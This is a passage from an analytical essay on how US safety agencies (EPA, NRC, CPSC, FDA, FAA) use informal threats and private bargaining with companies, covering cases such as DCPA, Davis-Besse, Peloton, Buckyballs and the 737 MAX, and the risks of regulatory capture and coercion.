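Besides bargaining, the EPA spent this time taking public comments on its assessment and doing a legally required comparison of DCPA's benefits and risks. It found that without DCPA, growers of specialty crops such as kale and bok choy could lose up to 20% of their revenue, although consumers would hardly notice. An order issued in mid-2023, without this work, might have been easier to challenge.

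The number of children the delay harmed is much harder to estimate. Researchers would need to know how many pregnant women worked with DCPA or lived near treated fields in those two years, and how the rat results apply to people. The damage may not show at birth, and few parents or doctors would connect a child's learning difficulties with a weedkiller the mother was exposed to at work years earlier.

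### The draft order at Davis-Besse

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, then dropped it in exchange for an agreement. The dispute concerned nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The vessel holds the fuel and the high-pressure water that cools it. If a nozzle broke off, the water would escape, and the fuel could melt if the backup systems also failed.

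In 2001 the NRC learned of cracked nozzles at a plant in South Carolina. It asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse was one of 14 plants due for inspection that autumn, according to CBS News. Its owner, FirstEnergy, would have had to shut the reactor down for the inspection, and wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the plant would close for refuelling anyway.

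All six other reactors from the manufacturer of Davis-Besse's reactor had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), NRC staff concluded in mid-September that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying. At the end of November, the NRC told FirstEnergy that a shutdown order had gone to the agency's commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it.

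The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and name an operator to start the emergency cooling in an accident. The NRC formally accepted within several days. The new date fell almost exactly halfway between the NRC's deadline and the date FirstEnergy had wanted, which was about 90 days later.

The draft order clearly had an effect, because after two months of exchanges over the evidence, FirstEnergy moved the shutdown date within a day of hearing about it. But by asking what would persuade it not to issue the order, the NRC had also shown that it would accept less than the order required.

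FirstEnergy's other concessions were worth little. One NRC official regarded the measures as "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracking over seven weeks. NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, though they learned only after approving the deal that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone with other duties. The NRC often records promises like these in a confirmatory action letter. The letter is not an order, but the NRC can issue one if the plant's owner breaks the promises.

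FirstEnergy shut the reactor down in February 2002 and on 7 March found a pineapple-sized hole in the vessel's lid. Boric acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at that spot, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue in the American commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The plant stayed shut for two years.

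### Why did the NRC drop the order?

GAO could not tell whether the NRC's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running had been reasonable, because the NRC had kept so few records of it. The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so staff used the guidance for changing a plant's licence. Nobody documented the meeting at which the NRC made the decision, and FirstEnergy did not receive the NRC's reasons until a year later.

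GAO also found that the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown for breach of the plant's licence conditions. It could not get that proof without an inspection, which required a shutdown, so staff based the draft order on the possibility of a hazardous condition instead.

The NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, was harsher. He concluded in December 2002 that the NRC had made the decision largely to reduce what an early shutdown would cost FirstEnergy, which would fit regulatory capture. The NRC disputed his conclusion, and GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute it. The anti-nuclear group NIRS claimed that internal emails showed the NRC had knowingly broken its own safety rules.

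In its reply to GAO, the NRC (2004) said there had been no legal objection to the draft order, and that it had not cited a weak legal basis as its reason for dropping the order. This makes it less likely that the power was too hard to use. The NRC's managers must have thought the extra risk acceptable, or been unwilling to impose the cost, or both.

The NRC put much of the blame on FirstEnergy. NRC staff had understood that the company had tried to clean old boric acid deposits off the lid, and the agency's own review found that the company's answers in 2001 did not match the facts. With accurate information, the agency might have discovered the damage a few months earlier. The NRC also pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. This suggests that the compromise did not cause the hole, but it also means that the reactor ran for seven more weeks with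 a hole in its lid.

### How risky were the seven weeks?

The NRC defended the later date largely with a calculation. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the reactor's core. Together, these give a core damage risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC put the added risk from seven weeks of operation at about 1 in 200,000. The published inputs give about 1 in 140,000, but the argument was about much larger differences.

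GAO compared the yearly figure with the NRC's guidance on licence changes, under which the agency generally rejects a change that adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 or more per year. The plant's risk was about five times that threshold. The NRC replied that it had never considered letting the plant run for a year without an inspection. Averaged over a year, seven weeks of operation added only about 5 in a million, which was within the guidance.

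A short period of danger adds less risk than a long one, as the NRC said. But under its guidance, an increase of that size was only marginally acceptable and called for further analysis. GAO also cited separate NRC guidance on relaxing a plant's operating rules, which suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, one-tenth of the NRC's seven-week figure.

More seriously, the calculation ignored corrosion. Three academic engineers who advised GAO concluded that this made the estimate too low. They also thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. The NRC answered that it had not anticipated such extensive damage because leaks at the six similar reactors had left only small amounts of dry boric acid, which does not corrode steel.

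The engineers thought it should have, because French plants had found corrosion from leaking coolant in the previous decade. An internal NRC memo from 1994 had recognised that a leak could corrode the lid, but the agency had decided that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. In 2001 the NRC was therefore negotiating with a risk estimate that made delay look safer than it was.

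### What each threat obtained

The table sets out what the companies did after each threat or order, and how quickly.

| Threat or order | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Superfund cleanup orders | 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients | Not measured |
| Notice to suspend a DCPA product over missing data, April 2022 | AMVAC delivered the full thyroid study | 4 months, after a 9-year wait |
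| Talks on DCPA with the emergency power in the background, from May 2023 | AMVAC dropped one product, asked to end turf uses and stopped sales | 11 months |
| Emergency order on DCPA, August 2024 | AMVAC agreed to cancel all remaining products | 22 days |
| Draft shutdown order for Davis-Besse, November 2001 | FirstEnergy offered to close six weeks earlier than it had planned, but seven weeks after the NRC's deadline | 1 day |

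FirstEnergy responded fastest but gave up only about half of what it wanted. AMVAC gave up everything within weeks, but only after the EPA issued an emergency order. One likely reason for the difference is who gained from delay. FirstEnergy could run its reactor while it negotiated, and growers could use DCPA while AMVAC proposed new labels. After the order, AMVAC lost sales for as long as it held out. A company that defies a Superfund order likewise risks a larger fine each day.

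However, a company can also gain from delay before the EPA issues a Superfund order, so the agency has good reason to issue one promptly when talks fail. Even a credible threat does not guarantee a quick cleanup. GE's factories stopped discharging into the Hudson in 1977, and the cleanup was still going on in 2010.

In both the DCPA and Davis-Besse cases, the agency needed evidence to make its threat credible, but the company controlled access to that evidence, a problem the bargaining model leaves out. The EPA eventually got its evidence by first making a smaller threat over the missing study. The NRC had no equally useful smaller step, because nobody could inspect the nozzles thoroughly until FirstEnergy had shut the reactor down.

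## What does the public lose when safety action is agreed in private?

When an agency and a company settle privately, people may not hear of a hazard in time to avoid it, and outsiders can't check the agency's reasons. Judges can't correct a mistake, and the next company learns little about what the law requires. The NRC took a year to tell even FirstEnergy why it had let Davis-Besse keep running. If it had issued its draft shutdown order instead, it would have had to state its grounds immediately, and FirstEnergy could have contested them.

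### Warning people about the hazard

While an agency and a company negotiate in private, people who own the product go on using it. For consumer goods, federal law can lengthen that period. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can publish about a product if the public could identify the manufacturer from the information. According to the text on GovInfo, the agency must normally send the company a summary at least 15 days before releasing the information. Under a 1981 amendment, if the company asks, the CPSC must also publish the company's comments, or a summary of them, with the warning.

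Companies have a fair claim to some protection of this kind, because an agency can blame the wrong product, as the FDA did when it mistakenly warned about tomatoes in 2008. But the waiting period also helps a company in negotiations. An agency that wants to warn people quickly has a reason to agree the wording with the company, which may then push for a milder warning.

The CPSC can also issue a warning without the company's agreement if it first publishes a finding that public health and safety requires shorter notice. It did this in 2021 in a dispute with the exercise equipment maker Peloton.

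In March 2021 Peloton announced that a child had died in an accident with its Tread+ treadmill, which could pull children, pets and objects under its rear roller. When the CPSC asked for information about the death, Peloton at first delayed, according to RetailWire's *Peloton's treadmill safety response may cause brand lasting damage* (2021). The agency had to issue a subpoena to learn the child's name, a step that the National Consumers League's *Consumer group calls on Peloton to recall treadmills* described as unusual.

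On 17 April the CPSC told people with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. By then it knew of 39 incidents, including the death, according to *Consumer regulatory agency issues 'urgent warning' about Peloton treadmill* (Deliso, 2021). The warning included the finding that allowed the agency to shorten the notice period (CPSC, 2021). *Timing and Control of Safety Notices* (Product Safety Letter, 2021) reports that the agency also printed a rebuttal from Peloton to comply with section 6(b). A few hours before the warning, the Washington Post had reported the dispute, citing an unnamed official familiar with the agency's concerns. Such leaks can bypass section 6(b), but they don't provide a published finding or guarantee the company a reply.

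Eighteen days after the warning, CPSC (2021) and Peloton jointly announced a recall with full refunds. Together with the recall of a second treadmill, it covered about 126,000 machines, according to the law-firm note *Peloton Recall Highlights Rise in Consumer Product Injuries During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). By then, reported incidents had risen to more than 70. Peloton may have handed over more reports, or owners may have come forward because of the warning. If owners did, the warning also gave the agency evidence it would not have obtained in private talks.

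It is unclear how much of the delay section 6(b) caused. During the dispute, Schakowsky (2021), who chaired the House subcommittee on consumer protection, asked the CPSC whether the section had slowed its investigation or its efforts to inform the public. About a month passed between Peloton's announcement and the warning, so a single 15-day notice could account for only about half of the delay. Peloton's slow response may account for much of the rest. The CPSC could also have made its finding earlier, though it might then have had less evidence to support it.

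### The agency's reasons

When the EPA suspended DCPA, it published the exposure estimates and safety ratios behind its decision in the Federal Register. Scientists could check the calculations, and growers could see why AMVAC's proposed label was not enough. An agency that makes an informal request often has no comparable duty to explain itself, even if the company refuses. The FDA, for example, has not explained why it never ordered Raw Farm to recall its cheese.

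Congress required the FDA to report each year on how it uses its food recall power, but the FDA reads that duty narrowly. The report must list formal letters and orders, as well as public health advisories that tell people not to eat a food because it is adulterated and poses an imminent danger to health. The FDA counts an advisory only if it has already sent the company the formal letter that can lead to an order. It argues that the duty covers only advisories connected with the recall power, because Congress created both the duty and the power in the same section of the law.

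The FDA therefore leaves out other consumer advisories, warning letters and outbreak reports. It publishes these on its website, so the public can still find them individually. But the annual report must also describe any listed advisory for which no test had confirmed the adulteration. On a broader reading, Congress would have a list of the times the FDA acted without a positive test when it told people not to eat a food it believed was dangerous. The list would show how much evidence the agency wants before warning the public, compared with what it wants before ordering a recall.

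Private requests are even less visible, because the report omits them whether companies agree or refuse. Congress therefore can't use the report to tell whether the recall power is an effective threat or whether the FDA is failing to act when companies refuse.

### Why a company usually cannot sue over a request

A company that disagrees with an informal request usually cannot get a judge to review it. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies' decisions, lets a company challenge only "final agency action". An action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences, the test Judge Merrick Garland applied in *Holistic Candlers and Consumers Association v. Food & Drug Administration* (2012).

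The case concerned ear candles, hollow tubes of waxed fabric that people place in an ear and light at the other end. In February 2010 the FDA sent warning letters to 15 manufacturers and distributors. It considered the candles unapproved medical devices because sellers claimed they treated problems such as headaches and ear infections. It had also received reports of burns and ruptured eardrums. The agency asked the companies to stop selling the candles and warned it might otherwise seize them or seek an injunction or financial penalties.

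Representatives of one company met FDA officials the next month. By the company's account, a senior official told them that the agency did not intend to approve ear candles but would consider their response before deciding what to do. The company never sent a response and instead joined other sellers and users in a lawsuit, arguing that the FDA had in effect outlawed the product.

The court accepted that such a ban would harm the manufacturers enough to let them sue. But it dismissed the case because the letters failed both parts of the test. The FDA had invited more information and said only that it "may" take action, so it had not finished deciding. The letters also did not oblige the companies to do anything or commit the FDA to enforcement. Garland added that the threat of having to defend a later case was not the kind of legal consequence the test requires, even though it might influence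 a company's decision.

According to the law firm Covington (2021), the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling and courts elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. Garland cited an earlier decision that applied the same rule to a CPSC letter asking a company to take corrective action voluntarily.

A company can ignore an FDA warning letter and defend itself if the government sues, but the FDA may leave the letter unresolved indefinitely. Nearly two years after sending letters to the ear-candle companies in the lawsuit, the agency had taken none of the steps it threatened. A company that defies a Superfund order also has to wait for its hearing, but the EPA must eventually sue to collect penalties. A company that gives in loses its chance to contest the legal basis for the request, as the law professor Lars Noah (2008) points out in *The Little Agency That Could*.

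People who think an agency has been too lenient face a similar obstacle. Noah notes that the FDA has largely unreviewable discretion over whether and how to use its enforcement powers. A patient who believes the FDA accepted too weak a remedy will therefore struggle to get a judge to review that decision.

Courts have made some exceptions. Garland distinguished a 1986 case in which a court agreed to review EPA letters about pesticide labels, because the agency had stated a firm position and gave no sign that it would reconsider. In 1992 another court heard a company's challenge after the FDA had advised government buyers to stop dealing with it. Yeary (2019) describes a ruling that a company could challenge a letter from the federal Medicare agency about how it calculated drug rebates, because the letter applied the law to that company's own case. Yeary thought the letter sounded a lot like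 an FDA warning letter.

A newer decision may offer companies a more general route to court. In January 2026 a federal court in Florida let a drug company, Hybrid Pharma, challenge a warning letter after the FDA had denied its petition to withdraw the letter. Dickos (2026), in *Can a Citizen Petition Denial Turn a Warning Letter Into Final Agency*, calls the decision the first of its kind. Other courts may not follow it, and a company using this route must still petition the agency and wait for an answer before it can sue.

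### No ruling for the next company

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can clarify the law for other companies. GE lost its challenge to Superfund orders, but other recipients learned when they could refuse an order without a penalty. If GE had settled privately, they might not have learned this.

No court has decided how much evidence the FDA needs to order a food recall, because Triangle never contested the agency's only recall order. In the bargaining model, each new company therefore has to guess p, the chance that an order would survive in court. A company that guesses too low may keep a dangerous food on sale, and one that guesses too high may give up more than the law would have required. Private deals elsewhere, including the terms agreed with the AI developer Anthropic in 2026, also leave other companies without a ruling to rely on.

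Agencies and their lawyers remember earlier agreements, however, and can use them in later negotiations. Noah describes how the FDA accused several drug companies of illegal promotion in the early 1990s. In 1991 Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to show the agency promotional material for about a dozen products before using it. Later that year Syntex, which made the painkiller Naprosyn, agreed to advance review of all its promotional material for two years. The law generally forbids the FDA to require advance review of drug advertising, but the agency had reportedly threatened to seize Syntex's whole stock of Naprosyn. These agreements helped establish advance review as a practice without a judge deciding whether the FDA could impose it on a company that refused.

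### Are informal threats legitimate?

Noah calls this kind of pressure "arm-twisting". An agency threatens to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit to make a company "voluntarily" do something the agency could not order directly. He developed the argument in a 1997 article and drew on it in 2008 to criticise the FDA. Before the FDA could order most food recalls, it used threats of court action and bad publicity to run a recall system Congress had not created. The FDA had also generally resisted proposals to give it an explicit recall power. One lawyer Noah quotes thought the agency feared that Congress would add slow and burdensome procedures.

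Noah accepts that many threats are an efficient way to do what Congress has authorised, so his objection to food recalls is weaker now that the FDA can order them. But an official who threatens an order by telephone can still avoid making the formal determination that the statute requires before the FDA sends a letter. Noah's objection applies in full to the drug-advertising agreements, because the FDA obtained a remedy that it apparently had no power to impose.

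Noah also thinks companies give in because they fear the FDA will retaliate later. He cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had not pressed potentially legitimate complaints for that reason. The survey is evidence of fear, which is enough to affect bargaining, but it doesn't show that the FDA retaliates. Noah also cites Congressman John Dingell, who said a fuller look at five alleged cases had shown the accusations to be premature.

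Jerry Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, describes how Maxfield & Oberton went out of business before anyone ruled on its product. The company sold Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets intended as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed magnets of this kind, which could block their intestines. The company added warnings and stopped supplying about 600 shops that did not meet its new safety conditions.

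In July 2012 the CPSC asked Maxfield & Oberton and other sellers to stop selling the magnets and recall them. Eleven companies agreed, but Maxfield & Oberton and one other did not comply immediately. CPSC staff then suggested to Maxfield & Oberton's main retailers that they remove the product, and Amazon and several others did. Maxfield & Oberton sent the CPSC a plan for corrective action on the day of its deadline, and the next morning the agency filed its first administrative complaint in 11 years. The company closed that December, before the case was over.

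Brito says the CPSC alleged only 22 injuries, about one for every 100,000 sets sold. The agency replied that children were still swallowing magnets and needing surgery despite the warnings. Both points matter, and a hearing would have been a good place to weigh them. But by then the retailers had stopped selling the magnets, and a hearing could not easily bring those retailers back. A shop that sells thousands of products has little reason to fight an agency over one of them. In *Regulating in the Shadows*, a paper for the conservative Federalist Society, Allison, Conde and colleagues (2017) make a similar complaint about officials who privately pressed banks to drop lawful but disfavoured businesses.

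The CPSC also used publicity against Peloton, but that case is easier to defend because the agency named the hazard publicly, made the finding the law required and printed the company's reply. Maxfield & Oberton had no such right of reply when officials contacted its retailers.

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, offers the main defence of informal threats. He argues that they are most useful when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, because a binding rule might then fix a mistake in place for years, while doing nothing would leave the public without a say. A threat is faster, and in his view the agency can usually withdraw it if it proves unnecessary. He thinks informal methods are much harder to justify in settled industries. Brito quotes him as saying that agencies' power is also limited because they have to take formal action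 if companies refuse.

Brito answers that agencies have other choices when the facts are unclear, such as opening an investigation or issuing an emergency rule. He also doubts that a regulator can make a good threat if it knows too little to write a good rule. And officials may not want to withdraw a mistaken threat, because doing so could damage their reputation.

The Peloton dispute fits Wu's argument fairly well. According to the National Consumers League, the CPSC had described a "different hazard pattern than is typically seen", and reports were still coming in. A warning let the CPSC act before it knew everything about the machine. But Wu's distinction between new and settled industries works poorly for food, a settled industry where an informal recall is easy to justify when people may eat contaminated cheese within days. How soon people could be hurt seems a better guide to when informal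 action is justified than the age of the industry.

Unclear facts can also be a reason to distrust a private deal. At Davis-Besse, nobody knew how badly the reactor's lid had corroded, and FirstEnergy could keep running the plant while it argued about the evidence. A threat deals with uncertainty quickly only if the company believes it. The check on agencies that Wu describes did little for Maxfield & Oberton, because the pressure on retailers had already done much of the damage by the time the CPSC took formal action.

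### When would disclosure slow a company down?

Negotiation can remove a product sooner than litigation. The CPSC announced in August 2012 that 11 magnet sellers had agreed to its requests, but its case against Maxfield & Oberton was still going on more than a year later. A contested cancellation of DCPA would also have been slow. USPlabs, by contrast, recalled its supplements within days of the FDA's formal letter. An agency that refused to negotiate would sometimes leave people exposed for longer, unless it could issue an emergency order in the meantime.

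A company may agree to safety action partly because the agreement is private. Noah says companies often prefer a voluntary recall because it gives them more control over what the public hears. An agency that announces its request at the start may therefore remove one of the company's reasons to cooperate.

The bargaining model shows how this could happen. Suppose a recall would cost a company $40 million. If it refuses, the company expects a 20% chance of an order that would cost it $100 million, plus $25 million in other losses, including $15 million from a public announcement that it had refused a request. The expected cost of refusing is $45 million, so the company agrees to the recall. Now suppose the agency announces the request at the start, and this does the same $15 million of damage whatever the company decides. Refusing then adds only $30 million in expected losses, less than the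 recall would cost, so the company refuses.

Publicity has the opposite effect if the damage keeps growing until the company agrees. Hospitals had begun to drop Sarepta's therapy before it agreed to pause shipments, and shops can keep removing a food until its producer recalls it. Early disclosure is therefore most likely to speed up a withdrawal when customers have alternatives. It is more likely to cause delay when most of the damage comes from the first headline, or when the company has evidence it might otherwise have shared. A company that expects the agency to publish its test results may hand over fewer, or insist that lawyers review every sentence first.

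These problems are smaller once the product is off the market. Publishing the agency's request and reasons then cannot delay the withdrawal, though it may make the next company more cautious. But the public often needs the warning sooner. In April 2021, families already had Peloton's treadmill at home and needed to know about the 39 incidents, whether or not the company had agreed to a refund.

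## Does private bargaining favour capture or coercion?

An agency that depends on a company's cooperation may ask it for too little, while one with a lot of discretion may use its leverage to get something unrelated to safety. Suppose a dangerous product needs a recall that would cost its maker $40 million, and the maker would accept up to $55 million in costs to avoid the consequences of refusing. An agency under the industry's influence might settle for a new label costing $25 million. An agency with a political grudge might get the recall and then demand unrelated concessions worth another $15 million. In both cases, the public would hear only that the two sides had reached a voluntary agreement.

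### What counts as capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulation as captured when it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Critics often allege capture because a company benefited from an agency's decision, which Carpenter and Moss think is far too little evidence.

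They ask anyone alleging capture to show three things:

- what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that critics could prove it wrong
- that policy moved away from this and towards the industry's interest
- that the industry deliberately acted in ways that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the move

A motive alone is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss draw an analogy to a murder in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police should look into the son, but the argument alone would not be enough to convict him.

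They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation, or replaced both it and the agency. A further kind, "corrosive" capture, weakens rules or enforcement. It is the most relevant to emergency powers, since an agency can weaken a power by never using it.

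Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases of capture. Private bargaining makes this more likely because it can leave little record. This is one reason the allegations of favouritism towards Davis-Besse's owner and Raw Farm remain unsettled. A failure to prove capture is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred when an agency negotiates by telephone than when it keeps minutes.

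### Cooperation can lead to capture

Regulators have good reasons to work closely with companies, since doing so can help them avoid harmful side effects. Reiss (2012) argues that researchers should stop name-calling and find out when a close relationship serves the public.

*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate often encourage capture too. The usual remedies for capture are to limit officials' discretion, give each agency several industries to regulate, and rotate staff. These make it harder for regulators and companies to build trust.

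They show the problem by adding capture to Scholz's repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a captured agency gives weight α to the company's payoff and 1 − α to its own. In an example with invented scores, each side gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one side cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. The agency takes advantage of a cooperative company by enforcing every rule to the letter, and the company takes advantage of a lenient agency by evading the rules.

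The agency then gains 5(1 − α) − 4, or 1 − 5α, by being harsh with a cooperative company, and 2 − 5α by punishing one that cheats. If α is below 0.2, the agency has an incentive to be harsh even with cooperative companies. Between 0.2 and 0.4, it leaves them alone but still punishes cheats. Above 0.4, it punishes neither. This is why Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some capture is desirable, although nobody can measure α in a real agency.

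Their remedy is to let public-interest groups see the regulator's information, join the negotiations and go to court if the regulator fails to act. A company that cheated would then risk punishment even if the regulator had become too friendly to impose it.

The group does not need to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s, when one of the two authors worked there, an Australian consumer federation had the resources to join only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for drafts and minutes. The standards body had reason to warn it about important issues, because the federation would probably find out later and cause trouble. A similar arrangement might suit urgent safety negotiations. For example, the EPA could have shown AMVAC's proposals for DCPA to a farmworkers' group without waiting for the group to join every discussion.

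However, someone would have to choose the group, and the group might have its own agenda or itself become too close to the company. A company might also share less if it expected leaks. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups influence regulators, and that their proposals are unlikely to do much good. Ayres and Braithwaite call their own case "purely theoretical" and want it tested in practice.

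### Does lobbying reduce car recalls?

In another essay in the same dissertation, Singh tested whether carmakers that spent more on lobbying recalled fewer cars. The quarterly data cover 14 carmakers from 2008 to 2016. Together they spent about $339 million on lobbying and issued 556 voluntary recalls, plus 80 that NHTSA had recommended. Like the other essay, this one leaves out parts from outside suppliers.

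Simply comparing lobbying with recalls could mislead, because a carmaker that expects a recall may lobby more. Singh therefore used political donations by residents of the counties where each carmaker had its headquarters or factories, excluding donations by car company employees. Singh's reasoning is that when residents donate more, politicians already pay attention to local interests, so the carmaker has less need to lobby. The donations should affect recalls only through lobbying.

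Singh estimates that each extra $417,014 of lobbying in a quarter is associated with one fewer voluntary recall, and each extra $1.55 million with one fewer recall recommended by NHTSA. The bargaining model predicts this pattern if lobbying lowers q, the carmaker's estimate of the chance of an order.

The estimate is too large to take literally. Ford spent $7.86 million on lobbying in the last quarter of 2013. At Singh's rate, that would have prevented nearly 19 voluntary recalls, but no carmaker in the data had more than 15 in any quarter. Over the whole period, lobbying would have prevented about 810 voluntary recalls, more than the 556 that took place.

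One likely reason is that local donations predict lobbying only weakly. The F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is about 5, and economists usually want at least 10. A weak predictor can produce very unreliable estimates. Donations may also rise and fall with the local economy, which could itself affect car sales and production.

The lobbying figures include spending on unrelated subjects such as tax, and omit what trade associations spent on the carmakers' behalf. The essay also does not show that the missing recalls involved dangerous defects, so it cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's standard on its own. Singh mentions more direct evidence of intent, a 2009 internal Toyota document that a congressional report later cited. The document listed a negotiated recall of Camry equipment, which had saved the company $100 million, as a "win". Toyota clearly wanted a cheap remedy, but only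 an engineering assessment could show whether this remedy was too weak.

### Southwest Airlines' missed inspections

A stronger case for capture comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. After an older Boeing 737 lost a large part of its hull in flight in 1988, the agency required regular checks for cracks in the hulls of these planes. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA inspector in charge of its maintenance that it had missed some of these checks.

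FAA rules required Southwest to ground the affected planes, but the inspector did not make it do so. Instead, he or she encouraged the airline to report the violation through a voluntary disclosure programme, which would spare it any penalty. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008), 46 planes made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the planes, it found cracks in five.

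Under the disclosure programme, the FAA waives penalties in return for information it might not otherwise get. This is a reasonable bargain if the airline fixes the underlying problem. But Southwest broke four safety directives eight times between December 2006 and mid-2008, and the FAA repeatedly accepted its disclosures without checking that the airline had a lasting solution. The inspector general blamed an "overly collaborative relationship". The Southwest manager in charge of disclosures had previously worked at the FAA under the inspector who dealt with Southwest, and had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving.

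The inspector knew about the missed checks and only had to tell Southwest to ground the planes, so neither poor information nor a lack of staff explains the eight days. But a lack of staff may have contributed to the FAA's wider failure to complete inspections. Its inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections at Southwest for at least five years, and a 2005 audit found that they missed 26% of planned inspections under the FAA's national programme.

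The case meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The FAA's own rule set out what the public interest required, and the agency was lenient repeatedly. AIN (2008), an aviation news service, quotes a House committee's finding that an FAA maintenance supervisor had repeatedly vetoed strong enforcement. The evidence about Southwest's intentions is weaker. The airline may have hired the former inspector for his influence or his expertise. One of the FAA inspectors who raised the alarm lost his oversight duties for five months after an anonymous complaint, but the claim that Southwest made the complaint is second-hand.

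The inspector may have been protecting the FAA's reputation as much as the airline. In a timeline prepared for Congress, the Office of Inspector General says he admitted that he should have grounded the planes but wanted to avoid a negative effect on the FAA.

The FAA's head of safety called the case an aberration, and the agency said an audit had found 99% compliance with its safety directives among American airlines, according to Defense Daily. Four airlines were still under investigation. The audit suggests that most airlines followed the directives, but it does not show how the FAA treated those that did not.

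The FAA agreed to bar former inspectors, for two years after they leave the agency, from representing an airline they had inspected. It rejected the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors, saying that this would uproot families and cost too much. It estimated that moving its principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year.

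### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA also faced accusations of capture in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX later than most other regulators. A MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, killing 157. In both accidents, flight-control software responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

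China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head said the agency's review gave no basis for a grounding, and Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the plane. On 13 March the FAA issued an emergency order grounding it, citing new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage that made the two crashes look similar.

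The phone call shows that Boeing tried to influence the government, but the FAA grounded the plane a day later. Caution about the evidence could explain the short delay. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA engineers had recommended a grounding soon after the second crash, while senior officials waited for more detailed data. Other regulators grounded the plane sooner, though they had less at stake if they wrongly grounded an American plane.

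No MAX crashed in those three days. The FAA's decision to let airlines keep flying the plane after the first crash, while Boeing worked on new software, mattered far more. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the fault. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

Poor information was part of the problem. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software before the plane entered service. Capture may also have contributed, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and a House committee concluded in 2020 that the agency had been too deferential to the company. But by December 2018 the FAA had its own estimate of the danger, so neither the earlier deception nor a shortage of staff can fully explain why it accepted that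 risk.

The FAA had acted much faster in January 2013, when it grounded Boeing's 787 after two non-fatal battery failures in ten days. This is evidence against the idea that the agency would never ground a Boeing plane. But officials in 2013 had clear physical evidence in the damaged batteries, while the cause of the second MAX crash was still uncertain, so comparing the two cases does not show how much Boeing's influence mattered in 2019.

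### When does pressure become unlawful coercion?

An agency can also push a company too hard, or for the wrong reasons. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered an allegation that a state official had used her power over insurers to weaken the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group.

Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which was investigating insurance that companies had sold to NRA members in breach of state law. According to the NRA, she told the insurance market Lloyd's after a school shooting in Florida in February 2018 that she would be lenient about its violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's later agreed to stop insuring the NRA.

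The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade businesses to avoid it. They may not threaten those businesses with official action in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. To tell persuasion from a threat, courts look at:

- the official's words and tone
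- whether the official has power over the business
- whether the business understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences

The insurance did violate the law, but this did not settle the case, because an official can use a genuine violation as leverage for an unlawful purpose. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from the damages claim because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

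The ruling does not make ordinary safety requests unlawful. The FDA can ask a dairy to recall contaminated cheese, and mention that it could order a recall, without trying to punish anyone's speech. When the CPSC asked shops to stop selling Maxfield & Oberton's magnets, it put indirect pressure on the company, much as Vullo allegedly did on the NRA, but its stated concern was injured children. Safety requests may be harder to distinguish from punishment for speech when they are made to AI companies, which sell potentially dangerous products and also take public positions on government policy.

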